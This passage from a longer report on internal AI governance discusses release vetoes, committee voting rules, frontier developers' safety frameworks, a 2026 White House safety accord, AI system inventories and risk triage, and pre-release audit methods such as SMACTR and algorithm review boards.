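The advisory group therefore cannot hold back a model if the leadership disagrees, but a committee of directors can. Advisers who cannot block a release may object more freely, since an objection has smaller consequences for their colleagues, and the executives remain clearly accountable for what they decide. The weakness of this arrangement is that the committee may have too little time to intervene. If the leadership rejects a recommendation on Wednesday and the release is on Thursday, the committee has only a few hours to learn of the dispute, understand it and act.

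A veto gives the challenger more power, but it also makes her responsible for the consequences of delay. A risk officer who has blocked two releases this year may feel unable to block a third, and may pass a model that she would have criticised if she were only an adviser. A company can meet the Federal Reserve's demand that challengers have the standing to get things changed without giving them a general veto. It could let its leadership overrule the risk officer only in writing, with reasons, and only after the board committee has had a fixed number of days to intervene. It could keep an outright veto for a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons.

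### One officer or a committee

A single officer can decide quickly, and everyone knows who is responsible. A committee can draw on more knowledge, but its value depends heavily on its voting rule. Suppose that each of five members would object to 60% of dangerous releases and, mistakenly, to 5% of sound ones, and that they judge independently.

| Rule | Dangerous releases stopped | Sound releases wrongly stopped |
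|---|---|---|
| One of them decides alone | 60% | 5% |
| A majority of the five decides | 68% | 0.1% |
| Any one of the five can veto | 99% | 23% |

Suppose five people review a release, and each independently has a 40% chance of missing a danger and a 5% chance of objecting to a sound release by mistake. If any of them can veto it, a dangerous release gets through with a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%, and a sound one with a probability of 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Majority voting almost eliminates mistaken refusals but catches only slightly more dangers than one reviewer would. A company that fears a catastrophe more than a delay should prefer the veto, at least for the worst risks.

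These numbers overstate how well committees perform, because real members are not independent. If all five rely on one briefing from the product team, they will tend to miss the same things, and in the extreme case the committee performs no better or worse than one officer under any of the rules. A committee gains most from members who bring separate evidence, such as a security engineer who has attacked the model and a lawyer who has read the complaints about the previous model.

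Anthropic's safety framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the versions in force during 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer together made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. When Anthropic announced in October 2024 that Jared Kaplan would become Responsible Scaling Officer, he was also its chief science officer. In Schuett's chart, separate executives lead research and risk, whereas someone who holds both posts has to challenge research that he also leads.

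Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the new version requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any decision to go ahead that is based partly on marginal risk. Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what already exists, including the danger from competitors' models. The requirement applies where a developer is most likely to talk itself into a release, by arguing that someone else's model is already as dangerous. It does not apply to decisions based only on the model's overall risk.

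Google DeepMind has relied on councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised that September, said that when a model came close to a dangerous capability, corporate bodies would review and approve the plan for dealing with it. The framework gave as examples the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Several councils can bring in more expertise than one officer has, but a list of examples doesn't specify which council must agree or what happens if they disagree.

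### Ties, silence and dismissal

If the chief executive breaks every tie between the heads of product and risk, the head of risk is only an adviser, whatever her job title. To give her more power, the company can treat a tie as a refusal or refer it to directors who have no part in running the product. The rule also matters when two people decide jointly, as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer did at Anthropic. Either can block a decision if both must sign, but if the rule only requires them to decide together, the more senior one will usually get their way.

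Reviewers may also not decide by the planned date. A product team can gain by handing over its evidence late if silence counts as consent, but a reviewer can stall a release indefinitely without giving a reason if it counts as refusal. A company could avoid both problems by holding the release until the reviewers answer and sending the matter to the board committee if they have not answered within, say, ten working days.

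A system already in use often needs a different default, because the harm continues while people wait for a meeting. The engineer on duty should be able to switch the system off at once, and a more senior person should have to approve switching it on again. This arrangement suits a chatbot that has begun to give out private data better than it suits a hospital's triage software, because switching off the triage software could hurt patients. The hospital therefore needs a manual fallback before it lets anyone switch the software off.

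These powers are of little use if the person who wants the release can dismiss the person who objects. The board can protect a chief risk officer or chief audit executive by keeping control of their appointment, pay and removal. Nor should a reviewer be quietly transferred, or have her staff cut, without the board's approval. Directors, in turn, depend on whoever elects them. Anthropic's Trust partly addresses this problem, since its trustees do not profit from a release.

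### What developers have put in writing

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, scored these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

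To see what was achievable, the researchers also scored an imaginary company that matched the best real score on each criterion. It scored 54%. Of the four areas they examined, governance, meaning who decides and who checks, had the widest gap between the median score (20%) and this composite (75%). For risk analysis and evaluation, the figures were 17% and 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that companies can copy governance from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed. If so, the low governance scores are harder to excuse, because companies can take steps such as appointing a risk officer without waiting for new research.

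Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and Microsoft, G42 and Cohere scored 25% each for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that the frameworks did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development.

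The scores measure written commitments, and conduct may be better or worse. A company that scores zero on internal audit may well employ auditors. Schuett found that the big technology companies all seemed to have an audit function, however much or little it knew about AI. The scoring also involves judgement, and it records whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. One of the researchers, Siméon Campos, was lead author of the proposal used as the benchmark, so a company that manages risk in some other way might reasonably dispute its mark.

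A company's written policies still matter, partly because of a California law, SB-53. Stelling and colleagues report that it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a statement that a developer "may consider" pausing is much harder to break than a promise to pause at a stated threshold.

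Two of the companies have since replaced or added to their written policies, so the scores are partly out of date. Anthropic's 34% describes a policy that it replaced in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, though the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of the company's approach. Newer documents are not necessarily stricter, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

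### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement on how developers should check themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere, whose frameworks SaferAI scored, are not among them.

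The signatories committed to four layers of controls and audits, which resemble the three lines with an outside auditor and a board committee added. The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | What the company must do | Place in the three lines model | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems | First line | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
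| Internal monitoring team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | Second or third line | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Outside the three lines | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | The board | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

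The internal monitoring team is the hardest to place, because its task of checking that controls work could belong to a risk team or to internal auditors. The accord, quoted at length in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, has the board committee receive reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests internal audit. But the team must also ensure that the company remedies any problems. In Schuett's version, auditors report shortcomings and leave the repairs to management, because an auditor who directs a repair later has to judge her own work. A signatory could satisfy the accord with one team that both checks controls and ensures problems are fixed, but it would then lose one of its lines of defence.

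Both the internal team and the external auditor have to establish whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether the controls are good enough. If a company intends its filter to block half of all requests for help with hacking, and it does, the filter is operating as intended. Somebody still has to judge whether half is acceptable, and the accord does not clearly give that job to the auditor.

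The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the controls being audited. The board committee could meet in January with no audit to discuss, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The meeting is also a weaker commitment than the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

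### What the accord leaves open

The accord is voluntary. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) notes that it carries no penalties and leaves the policing to the companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord's text says that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that the task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents.

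Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the whole approach, saying that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The public deadlines partly address her objection. Anyone can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor, and a company that has not would have to explain itself to customers, investors and the White House. Outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the auditor is any good.

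The companies choose their own auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, called the accord's weakness a "giant loophole" and asked who audits the auditors. She heads a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. The terms on which outsiders work largely determine the value of their reports.

The board committee's independence will also vary by company. OpenAI has had a safety committee of directors since May 2024, so this part of the accord may require little change there. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg runs the company and controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him.

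None of the four layers names anyone who can halt a release. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes the problems the committee hears about, but the company could release a model first and fix them a month later. OpenAI's committee already has the power to delay a release, and the other signatories could give theirs the same power in the minimum standards due by 31 January. Without that power, a company could comply with every part of the accord and still not have settled whether its head of product or its head of risk decides on a release.

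## Listing the systems and choosing which get full review

A risk officer with the power to stop releases can only stop systems she knows about. The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which backs loans to small firms, published its first list of AI uses in March 2026, although rules requiring one had been in development since 2020. SBA officials told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that staff turnover and a lack of documentation prevented them from determining why earlier lists were missing.

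Internal oversight starts with an inventory of every AI system the organisation uses or is developing. Few organisations can examine every system closely, so they also need to triage them, sorting them by risk to decide how much review each receives.

### What counts as one system

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, lists AI by "use case", meaning the application of an AI technique to a particular business need. One use case can include several models. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit of the IRS's inventory, shows that this definition can be interpreted in different ways. The IRS had built a tool to select tax returns for research audits, and two other units had begun using it to select returns for audits aimed at noncompliance. The IRS kept all three uses in one entry because they had a similar goal. GAO wanted separate entries because the uses affected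 different taxpayers and could each carry different risks.

GAO has the better argument. If a bank's model for personal loans also scores car loans, a single entry can't show that nobody has tested it on car buyers. A workable rule is to open a new entry whenever the purpose, the people affected or the responsible manager changes, and to give all entries built on the same model a shared reference number so that the bank can find every use when the vendor updates the model. A reviewer can still examine closely related uses together.

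### What an entry records

An entry should let a stranger understand the system and work out whom to call about it. The IRS already asks for much of the following:

- the purpose and expected benefit, in plain words
- the owner, and every unit that builds or uses the system
- the supplier, model and version
- the data that goes in, especially personal data, and what comes out
- the decision that the output affects, and roughly how many people it touches
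- the stage, such as pilot or in operation, with dates
- the risk rating, who gave it, when and why

In June 2025, more than a quarter of the IRS's entries for AI use cases listed no expected benefit, and nearly a tenth were missing a status or stage. The IRS had suspended its quality checks earlier that year after losing staff, and it accepted entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is reasonable for a few weeks, but such entries contain too little information to judge a system's risk. An organisation could treat incomplete entries as high risk until the owners fill them in, which would give owners a reason to do so quickly.

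### Finding what nobody registered

Purchased tools are easy to miss because the buyer may not know they contain AI. The IRS paid ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology. IRS officials told GAO they had not known ID.me was using AI. The IRS's criminal investigators also had several contracted AI tools that were missing from the inventory. The officials responsible knew the IRS had a governance process but did not know it covered contracted tools.

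Procurement staff can search existing contracts for AI-related terms. This misses contracts that describe the result the agency wants but not the technology, so staff should also require suppliers to disclose any AI and report any they add later. Common office software needs a lighter method. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets federal agencies certify on a form that they use certain commercial products instead of listing each use. They must still list any high-impact use, so someone has to assess the risk of a use before leaving it off the list.

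Other tools never pass through procurement, because employees sign up for them with a company card or a free account. The organisation can find many of these by checking expense claims, network logs and the list of outside services that staff log into with their work accounts. It will probably find more by offering an amnesty, since people who expect punishment for using a chatbot will use it on their own phones.

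New uses of old systems also leave traces, such as a department gaining access to a model or new data feeding into it. Even so, systems can be added to the inventory late. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool that looks for possible insider threats among users of its systems, but the tool did not appear in the inventory until June 2025.

A growing inventory may reflect better reporting as well as more use of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses across the federal government, up 105% in a year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the rise at nearly 70%, which implies a higher starting figure for 2024. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began reporting research projects it had previously left out.

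### Four questions for triage

Triage usually has to rely on a short description because nobody has examined the system yet. The person doing it can ask how bad the worst plausible error would be, how many people it could affect, whether anyone could undo it, and whom it would harm. A wrong dose of chemotherapy may kill, while a wrong film recommendation is trivial and easily reversed. Children, patients and people who do not know that a system is judging them are less able to protect themselves, so systems that affect them deserve more scrutiny even when the possible errors are no worse.

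Adding up scores for the four questions can lead to bad decisions. Suppose each score runs from 1 to 5 and a total of 15 triggers full review. A dosing tool for 30 patients a year might score 5 for severity, 5 for irreversibility, 3 for the people affected and 1 for scale. Its total would be 14, so it would not get full review. It is safer to send a system to full review if it scores high enough on any one question.

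### What a leaner triage costs

Suppose a company receives 1,000 proposals a month, of which 20 are high risk, and a full review takes ten hours. A cautious triage catches 90% of the high-risk proposals and wrongly sends 10% of the rest to full review. A less cautious one catches 70% and wrongly sends 3%.

| Each month | Cautious triage | Lean triage |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk proposals sent to full review | 18 | 14 |
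| High-risk proposals missed | 2 | 6 |
| Other proposals sent to full review | 98 | about 29 |
| All full reviews | 116 | about 43 |
| Hours of full review | 1,160 | about 434 |

The lean triage saves about 726 hours a month, roughly the work of five people, but four more high-risk systems go without full review each month, or 48 a year. The company saves about 182 hours for each additional high-risk system that isn't fully reviewed.

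Full review will not catch every fault either. If it finds and fixes the danger in 80% of the high-risk systems it examines, the lean triage lets through 3.2 more dangerous systems a month and saves about 227 hours for each one, or about $23,000 at $100 an hour. That saving might be worthwhile if the typical harm is an embarrassing chatbot answer, but it is hard to justify if the typical harm is thousands of people wrongly refused loans.

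Managers will still feel pressure to choose the lean version, because nobody complains about missed systems until something goes wrong. Under the cautious version, 98 of the 116 reviews each month concern proposals that were not high risk, and the teams behind them complain about the wait.

A quick second check can save much of the time that false alarms would take up in full review. Suppose a specialist spends an hour on each of the 116 flagged proposals and clears two-thirds of the false alarms, but wrongly clears one high-risk proposal. About 50 proposals then go to full review. The company spends around 616 hours in total and misses three high-risk systems, half as many as under the lean triage.

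### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses

Microsoft sends a project to its Sensitive Uses team if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential impact on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Any one of these effects is enough, so a small project with severe consequences is referred even if it would score low on average. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives the example of a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare.

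The team handled more than 450 cases from July 2025 to June 2026, about a quarter of the more than 1,900 it has received since 2019. Over 30% of the recent cases involved agents or other autonomous features, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers. Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and arrange meetings, qualified because of what it could do on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* also describes a separate category of restricted uses, which are subject to specific limits on development or deployment.

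Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through pre-release review in the same year. For these, employees answer a small set of factual questions, and software sends them to the relevant requirements. Factual questions are a sensible choice because an engineer who wants to launch may honestly believe that her product is low risk, but she has less room for optimism when asked whether it handles health records. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the process. The case numbers cover only the work that reached reviewers, so checks of this kind are the only way to measure how much was wrongly left out.

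### The US government's high-impact category

Federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). It defines AI as high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety, or access to credit and jobs. It also lists purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud against government services.

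An official who decides that a listed use does not meet the definition must tell the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and the chief AI officer can overrule the decision. The agency must publish a summary. High-impact uses require testing before deployment, an impact assessment reviewed by someone outside the development team, continued monitoring and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies and tracks them. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would block critical operations.

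The best feature of this scheme is that whoever wants the lower rating must explain why. Its weakness is the phrase "principal basis". Agencies labelled 12% of their 2025 uses high-impact and ruled that another 110, though presumed high-impact, were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, a test she called "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, would instead ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to establish.

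Friedler's test would also cover systems where a caseworker formally makes the final decision but tends to defer to the algorithm, as in Green's examples. Under the memorandum, a system can be rated high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

A high rating does not guarantee prompt review, either. Under the previous scheme, agencies identified 227 uses that could affect rights or safety, and CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* records that 206 of them got extensions of up to a year to meet the requirements. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 2026 to comply, after which they had to stop any high-impact use that did not. In December 2025, Government Executive (2025) reported that a later OMB memorandum also required language models to be "truth-seeking". Inspectors were still applying the high-impact definition in September 2026.

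### Duke's tests on its own patients

Duke University's health system in North Carolina registers the algorithms that it proposes to use in patient care, whether it built or bought them. *A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya and colleagues, 2022) described the programme, which was then managing 52 models. An algorithm first runs silently on live patient data, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, so that staff can compare them with what happened. It then goes into limited use, to test whether it improves care, before general deployment. A committee decides whether each algorithm may move to the next stage.

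Hospitals have good reason to test a product even if it already works elsewhere. Wong and colleagues (2021) examined a widely used commercial model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. The developer had reported considerably better accuracy.

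Silent testing catches problems that a form cannot, because neither the vendor nor the hospital knows beforehand how well the model will work on the hospital's own patients. But it takes time and data scientists, and a small hospital may not have enough of either. It could keep the full procedure for tools that influence diagnosis or treatment and give scheduling software a lighter check.

### Meta automates its risk reviews

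Citing internal documents, NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Until then, human reviewers generally had to approve new features and updates for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements. People would review a project only if it raised new risks or its team asked for a review. The documents also showed that Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

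Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions and was automating only low-risk ones, while human experts would still handle novel and complex issues. It also said it audited the automated decisions. A former executive told NPR that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny, would create more risk. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, saw room for some automation. But he pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them on other things. He said earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed important problems.

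In October 2025 Meta laid off employees in its risk organisation, telling staff that it had moved from manual reviews to a more consistent and automated process. The layoffs made this change harder to reverse, because experienced reviewers take time to replace.

The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because even the cautious triage in the invented example lets 88% of proposals through without full review. The important number is how many dangerous projects are among the 90%, which Meta's critics could not know. Meta could estimate it by having independent reviewers assess a random sample of the automated approvals without seeing the original decisions. Publishing the results would answer Krieger better than repeating that the automated decisions are low risk.

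### How triage goes wrong

The most common weakness is that the team seeking approval also rates the risk. The Small Business Administration (SBA) ran a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans and left it out of its inventory. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), managers told the agency's inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, although the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. The managers may have been sincere, but a high-impact rating would have meant more work for them.

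A central office can also favour the lower rating. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency considers AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants unlikely to need the stricter treatment. But pre-employment screening is on M-25-21's list of presumed high-impact purposes. The two positions are compatible only if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. An agency would have to look at how its recruiters use the output to know whether that is true.

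Records can reveal biased ratings. The questionnaire's edit history shows whether a team changed its answers after first getting a high rating. Rating dates show whether labels disappear shortly before a deadline, as some did from federal inventories around April 2026. Such changes may have good reasons, but each should have an explanation on file. The most direct check is for someone outside the team to re-rate a random sample of the proposals that did not get full review. In the invented example, re-rating 50 a month under the lean triage, at an hour each, would find about four missed high-risk systems in a year, assuming the checker recognised them.

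Teams can also avoid full review by splitting a project into smaller changes, deliberately or not. Suppose a company's assistant gains a memory in March, access to users' email in May and the ability to send messages in July. Each change looks minor compared with the previous version, but by July the company has an agent that nobody has fully reviewed. Listing all of a product's approvals in date order would reveal this pattern. The people doing triage should compare each proposal with the last fully reviewed version, not just the most recent one.

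Finally, an organisation may never re-rate a system, even if its use changes. The IRS's audit-selection tool began as research and later helped decide whom to audit. M-25-21 counts a significant change in context, scope or purpose as a "significant modification", even if the software stays the same. An auditor can look for outdated ratings by checking whether each system's users, business units or data sources have changed since it was rated. A model rated in 2023 for use on 40 employees and now used on 200,000 customers needs a new rating. This check depends on a stable identifier for each system, and FedScoop found that some agencies do not keep the identifiers they are required to have. If a system's name and description also change, an auditor may be unable to tell that a high-stakes system was listed as a harmless pilot the year before.

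## Reviewing a system before release

Once triage has sent a system to full review, the reviewers need to know what to examine, in what order, and what should make them stop. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure called SMACTR, after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artefact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries it out while the product is still in development. Raji and colleagues call this an internal audit, though it is closer to a bank's model validation because it examines one product against stated principles. A bank's internal auditors mostly check procedures.

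### A photo booth goes through SMACTR

In one of the paper's examples, an invented photo company called Happy-Go-Lucky wants its booths to take a picture when the customer smiles. The consultancy building the smile detector has committed to the principles of transparency, fairness, safety, responsibility and privacy. The review finds things to fix even though the worst likely outcome is an annoyed customer.

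| Stage | Question | Main documents | What would halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Should anyone build this, and whom could it affect? | Ethical review of the use; social impact assessment | The purpose conflicts with the company's principles |
| Mapping | Who built what, and how could it fail? | Map of the people involved; interview notes; first list of possible failures | Nobody can explain or answer for an important part |
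| Artefact collection | Do the necessary records exist? | Checklist; records of the model and its data | Records are missing |
| Testing | Does the system fail in the ways people feared? | Test results; chart of risks by likelihood and severity | A failure is both likely and severe |
| Reflection | Should the company go ahead, and with what changes? | Repair plan; full design history; summary report | The team has no credible way to fix a serious problem |

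Raji and colleagues explicitly state only two of these stopping points. The auditors need complete records before they can begin their review, and the company may stall or cancel a project at the end. The others follow from each stage's purpose.

During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements, look at similar products and ask who will stand in front of the booth. They hardly touch the software. An ethics board then reviews the idea. Raji and colleagues want the board to include independent experts and people from marginalised groups, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. The board would approve the smile detector, but if the client also wanted to record which shoppers looked unhappy, the board might stop the project before anyone wrote any code.

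In the mapping stage, the auditors interview the people who made the system, because decisions that each looked sensible to one team can combine badly. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method that lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences of each. For example, the photo booth's smile detector could miss the smiles of autistic people, or of people from cultures with different norms for smiling in photographs. An average would hide this, because a detector that missed half the smiles of 5% of customers and 2% of everyone else's would still catch about 96% of smiles overall.

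During artefact collection, the auditors mostly gather documents. They need a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was made and what it contains, and a model card, which describes how a model works, what it is for and how well it performs for different groups. The developers trained the smile detector on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. Its datasheet shows that 58% of the faces are labelled "female", which is fairly balanced, but 78% belong to people aged 45 or under, and the mix of skin tones is heavily skewed. The model card lists the risk that someone might mistake a smile for happiness. If such records are missing, the auditors can require the team to write them or help to reconstruct them, but records written from memory are weaker evidence.

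The auditors then try to make the detector fail, using the list from the mapping stage to choose their inputs. They rate each risk as high, medium or low by how often the failure occurs and how much harm it would do. In the example, the detector works less well for some groups, which threatens the fairness principle. It also handles images of faces, which are biometric data, so privacy is at risk.

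In the reflection stage, auditors and engineers agree on repairs. They could retrain the detector on more varied faces, treat a smile as a pose rather than a sign of emotion, and switch the automatic trigger off by default, so it works only after the customer gives permission on the screen. With those changes, the consultancy could approve the booth. The auditors put all the documents in a design history file, an idea borrowed from the medical device industry, so someone can later reconstruct who decided what. For a second invented client, which wants software to screen reports of child abuse, Raji and colleagues think the same process might well end in cancellation.

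### What SMACTR leaves undecided

SMACTR does not set a threshold for acceptable performance. If the repaired detector catches 97% of young customers' smiles and 90% of older customers', reviewers must decide for themselves whether that is good enough. Raji and colleagues note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and they think ethical reviews could develop similar thresholds, but they don't propose any. A company should at least write down its own threshold before testing, because a team that has already seen the 90% result will be tempted to accept it.

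Internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and Raji and colleagues warn that an audit can become reputation management. They regard internal audits as one part of a wider system of checks. Their method does not cover which systems should be audited. They also acknowledge that AI teams, which work in quick cycles, leave less of a paper trail than aircraft makers do. Both clients in their examples are invented, so the examples show how to fill in the documents but provide no evidence that doing so prevents harm.

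### Eight review boards

SMACTR involves an ethics board in the first stage, but many organisations give a board the whole review. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight of them worked in organisations with a board that reviews algorithms.

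| Sector | What the board reviews | Its power over the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Selected systems, according to risk | None |
| Technology | Documents | None |
| Health | Everything | Majority vote |
| Health | Documents | Unanimous vote |
| Health | Everything | The two chairs decide |
| Health | Whatever developers ask it to review | None |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | Consensus |

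The board that sees only what developers choose to bring is in theory the weakest of these, because a team with something to hide can avoid review by not asking for it. It could still help a team that wants advice.

A board's membership depends on the work it reviews. One health board requires a regulatory expert, a biostatistician and an operational leader, and calls in others, such as a health equity specialist, when needed. Boards of a dozen or more people sometimes hand each case to three or four members. Five of the eight boards rely on volunteers. Two interviewees had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get timely work from volunteers who put their main jobs first. A company can avoid that problem by making reviews part of members' jobs and reducing their other duties.

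Deciding when to hold the review is harder. Before development starts, the team can still change its plans easily, but the board has nothing to test. Just before launch, the board has evidence, but the company has spent its money and may have announced a date. Several interviewees wanted the board involved from the planning stage, and some boards review a system at several checkpoints. This can be slow, though a finance interviewee reported near-instant approval for low-risk models and two weeks to a month for complex ones. In one health organisation, a tool that works with electronic patient records can take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each.

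The board also needs more than the developers' summary. If reviewers of the smile detector see only a report of 96% accuracy, they will not learn which customers it fails. They should be able to see failed tests as well as passed ones, ask for new tests, and talk to engineers without a manager in the room. Raji and colleagues point out that financial auditors typically have this kind of access to people and records. One organisation in the interviews required developers to present every algorithm at a meeting open to other data scientists. Another dropped compulsory presentations because they took too much time to arrange. Written reviews are easier to schedule, but following up on an evasive answer by email may take days.

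Some conflicts of interest are easy to spot. A reviewer should not judge a system she helped to build, or one whose launch affects her bonus. It is harder to deal with colleagues who review one another's projects and are lenient in the hope of similar treatment. It would help to bring in reviewers from departments that never submit projects, and to prevent the product's managers from appointing reviewers.

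Finally, the board should give written reasons, including the evidence it relied on, any conditions and any dissent. The product team then knows what to fix, and the board can treat similar cases the same way later. An appeal should go to somebody other than the executive who wants the launch, and the team should have to point to a mistake or produce new evidence. Staff who think the board has approved a dangerous system also need a right of appeal, because if only product teams can appeal, the process will correct only the decisions that were too cautious.

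### Whether review boards work

Hadley and colleagues' interviews support the claim that practitioners like boards, but not the broader conclusion they draw, that boards are among the more effective forms of internal AI governance. Seven of the nine interviewees who did not report having a board thought one would be promising. No interviewee considered the ethics committees that approve research on human subjects sufficient for AI. Those committees often exempt data projects, and they do not monitor systems in use because their remit ends with the research.

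Almost none of the interviewees could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some counted reviews or registered tools, but none had a threshold for success. One finance organisation treated the absence of public failures as a sign of success, though that may just reflect luck. The researchers deliberately sought people likely to take part in responsible AI work, so finding eight boards among 17 interviewees doesn't mean that about half of all organisations have one. Thirteen interviewees named financial tension as an obstacle, and seven of them said colleagues thought governance lost money by slowing development.

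Under Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues described in 2021, researchers applying to an AI grant programme could not receive funds until they had written down their project's risks to society, proposed ways to reduce them, and worked through the statement with a panel of academics. After a year, all the researchers surveyed were willing to use the process again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. Because there were few respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure runs from 37% to 77%.

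These answers suggest that a compulsory review need not alienate the people who go through it. They cannot show that the projects became less harmful, because the researchers were judging their own work, no comparison group received money without a review, and the panel examined proposals rather than finished systems.

### Challenge by a second group of experts

Most boards discuss a system that somebody else has tested, but in bank model validation the people who challenge a model do their own technical work. For fifteen years, US banks organised validation around SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. Fintech companies and insurers also copied its approach.

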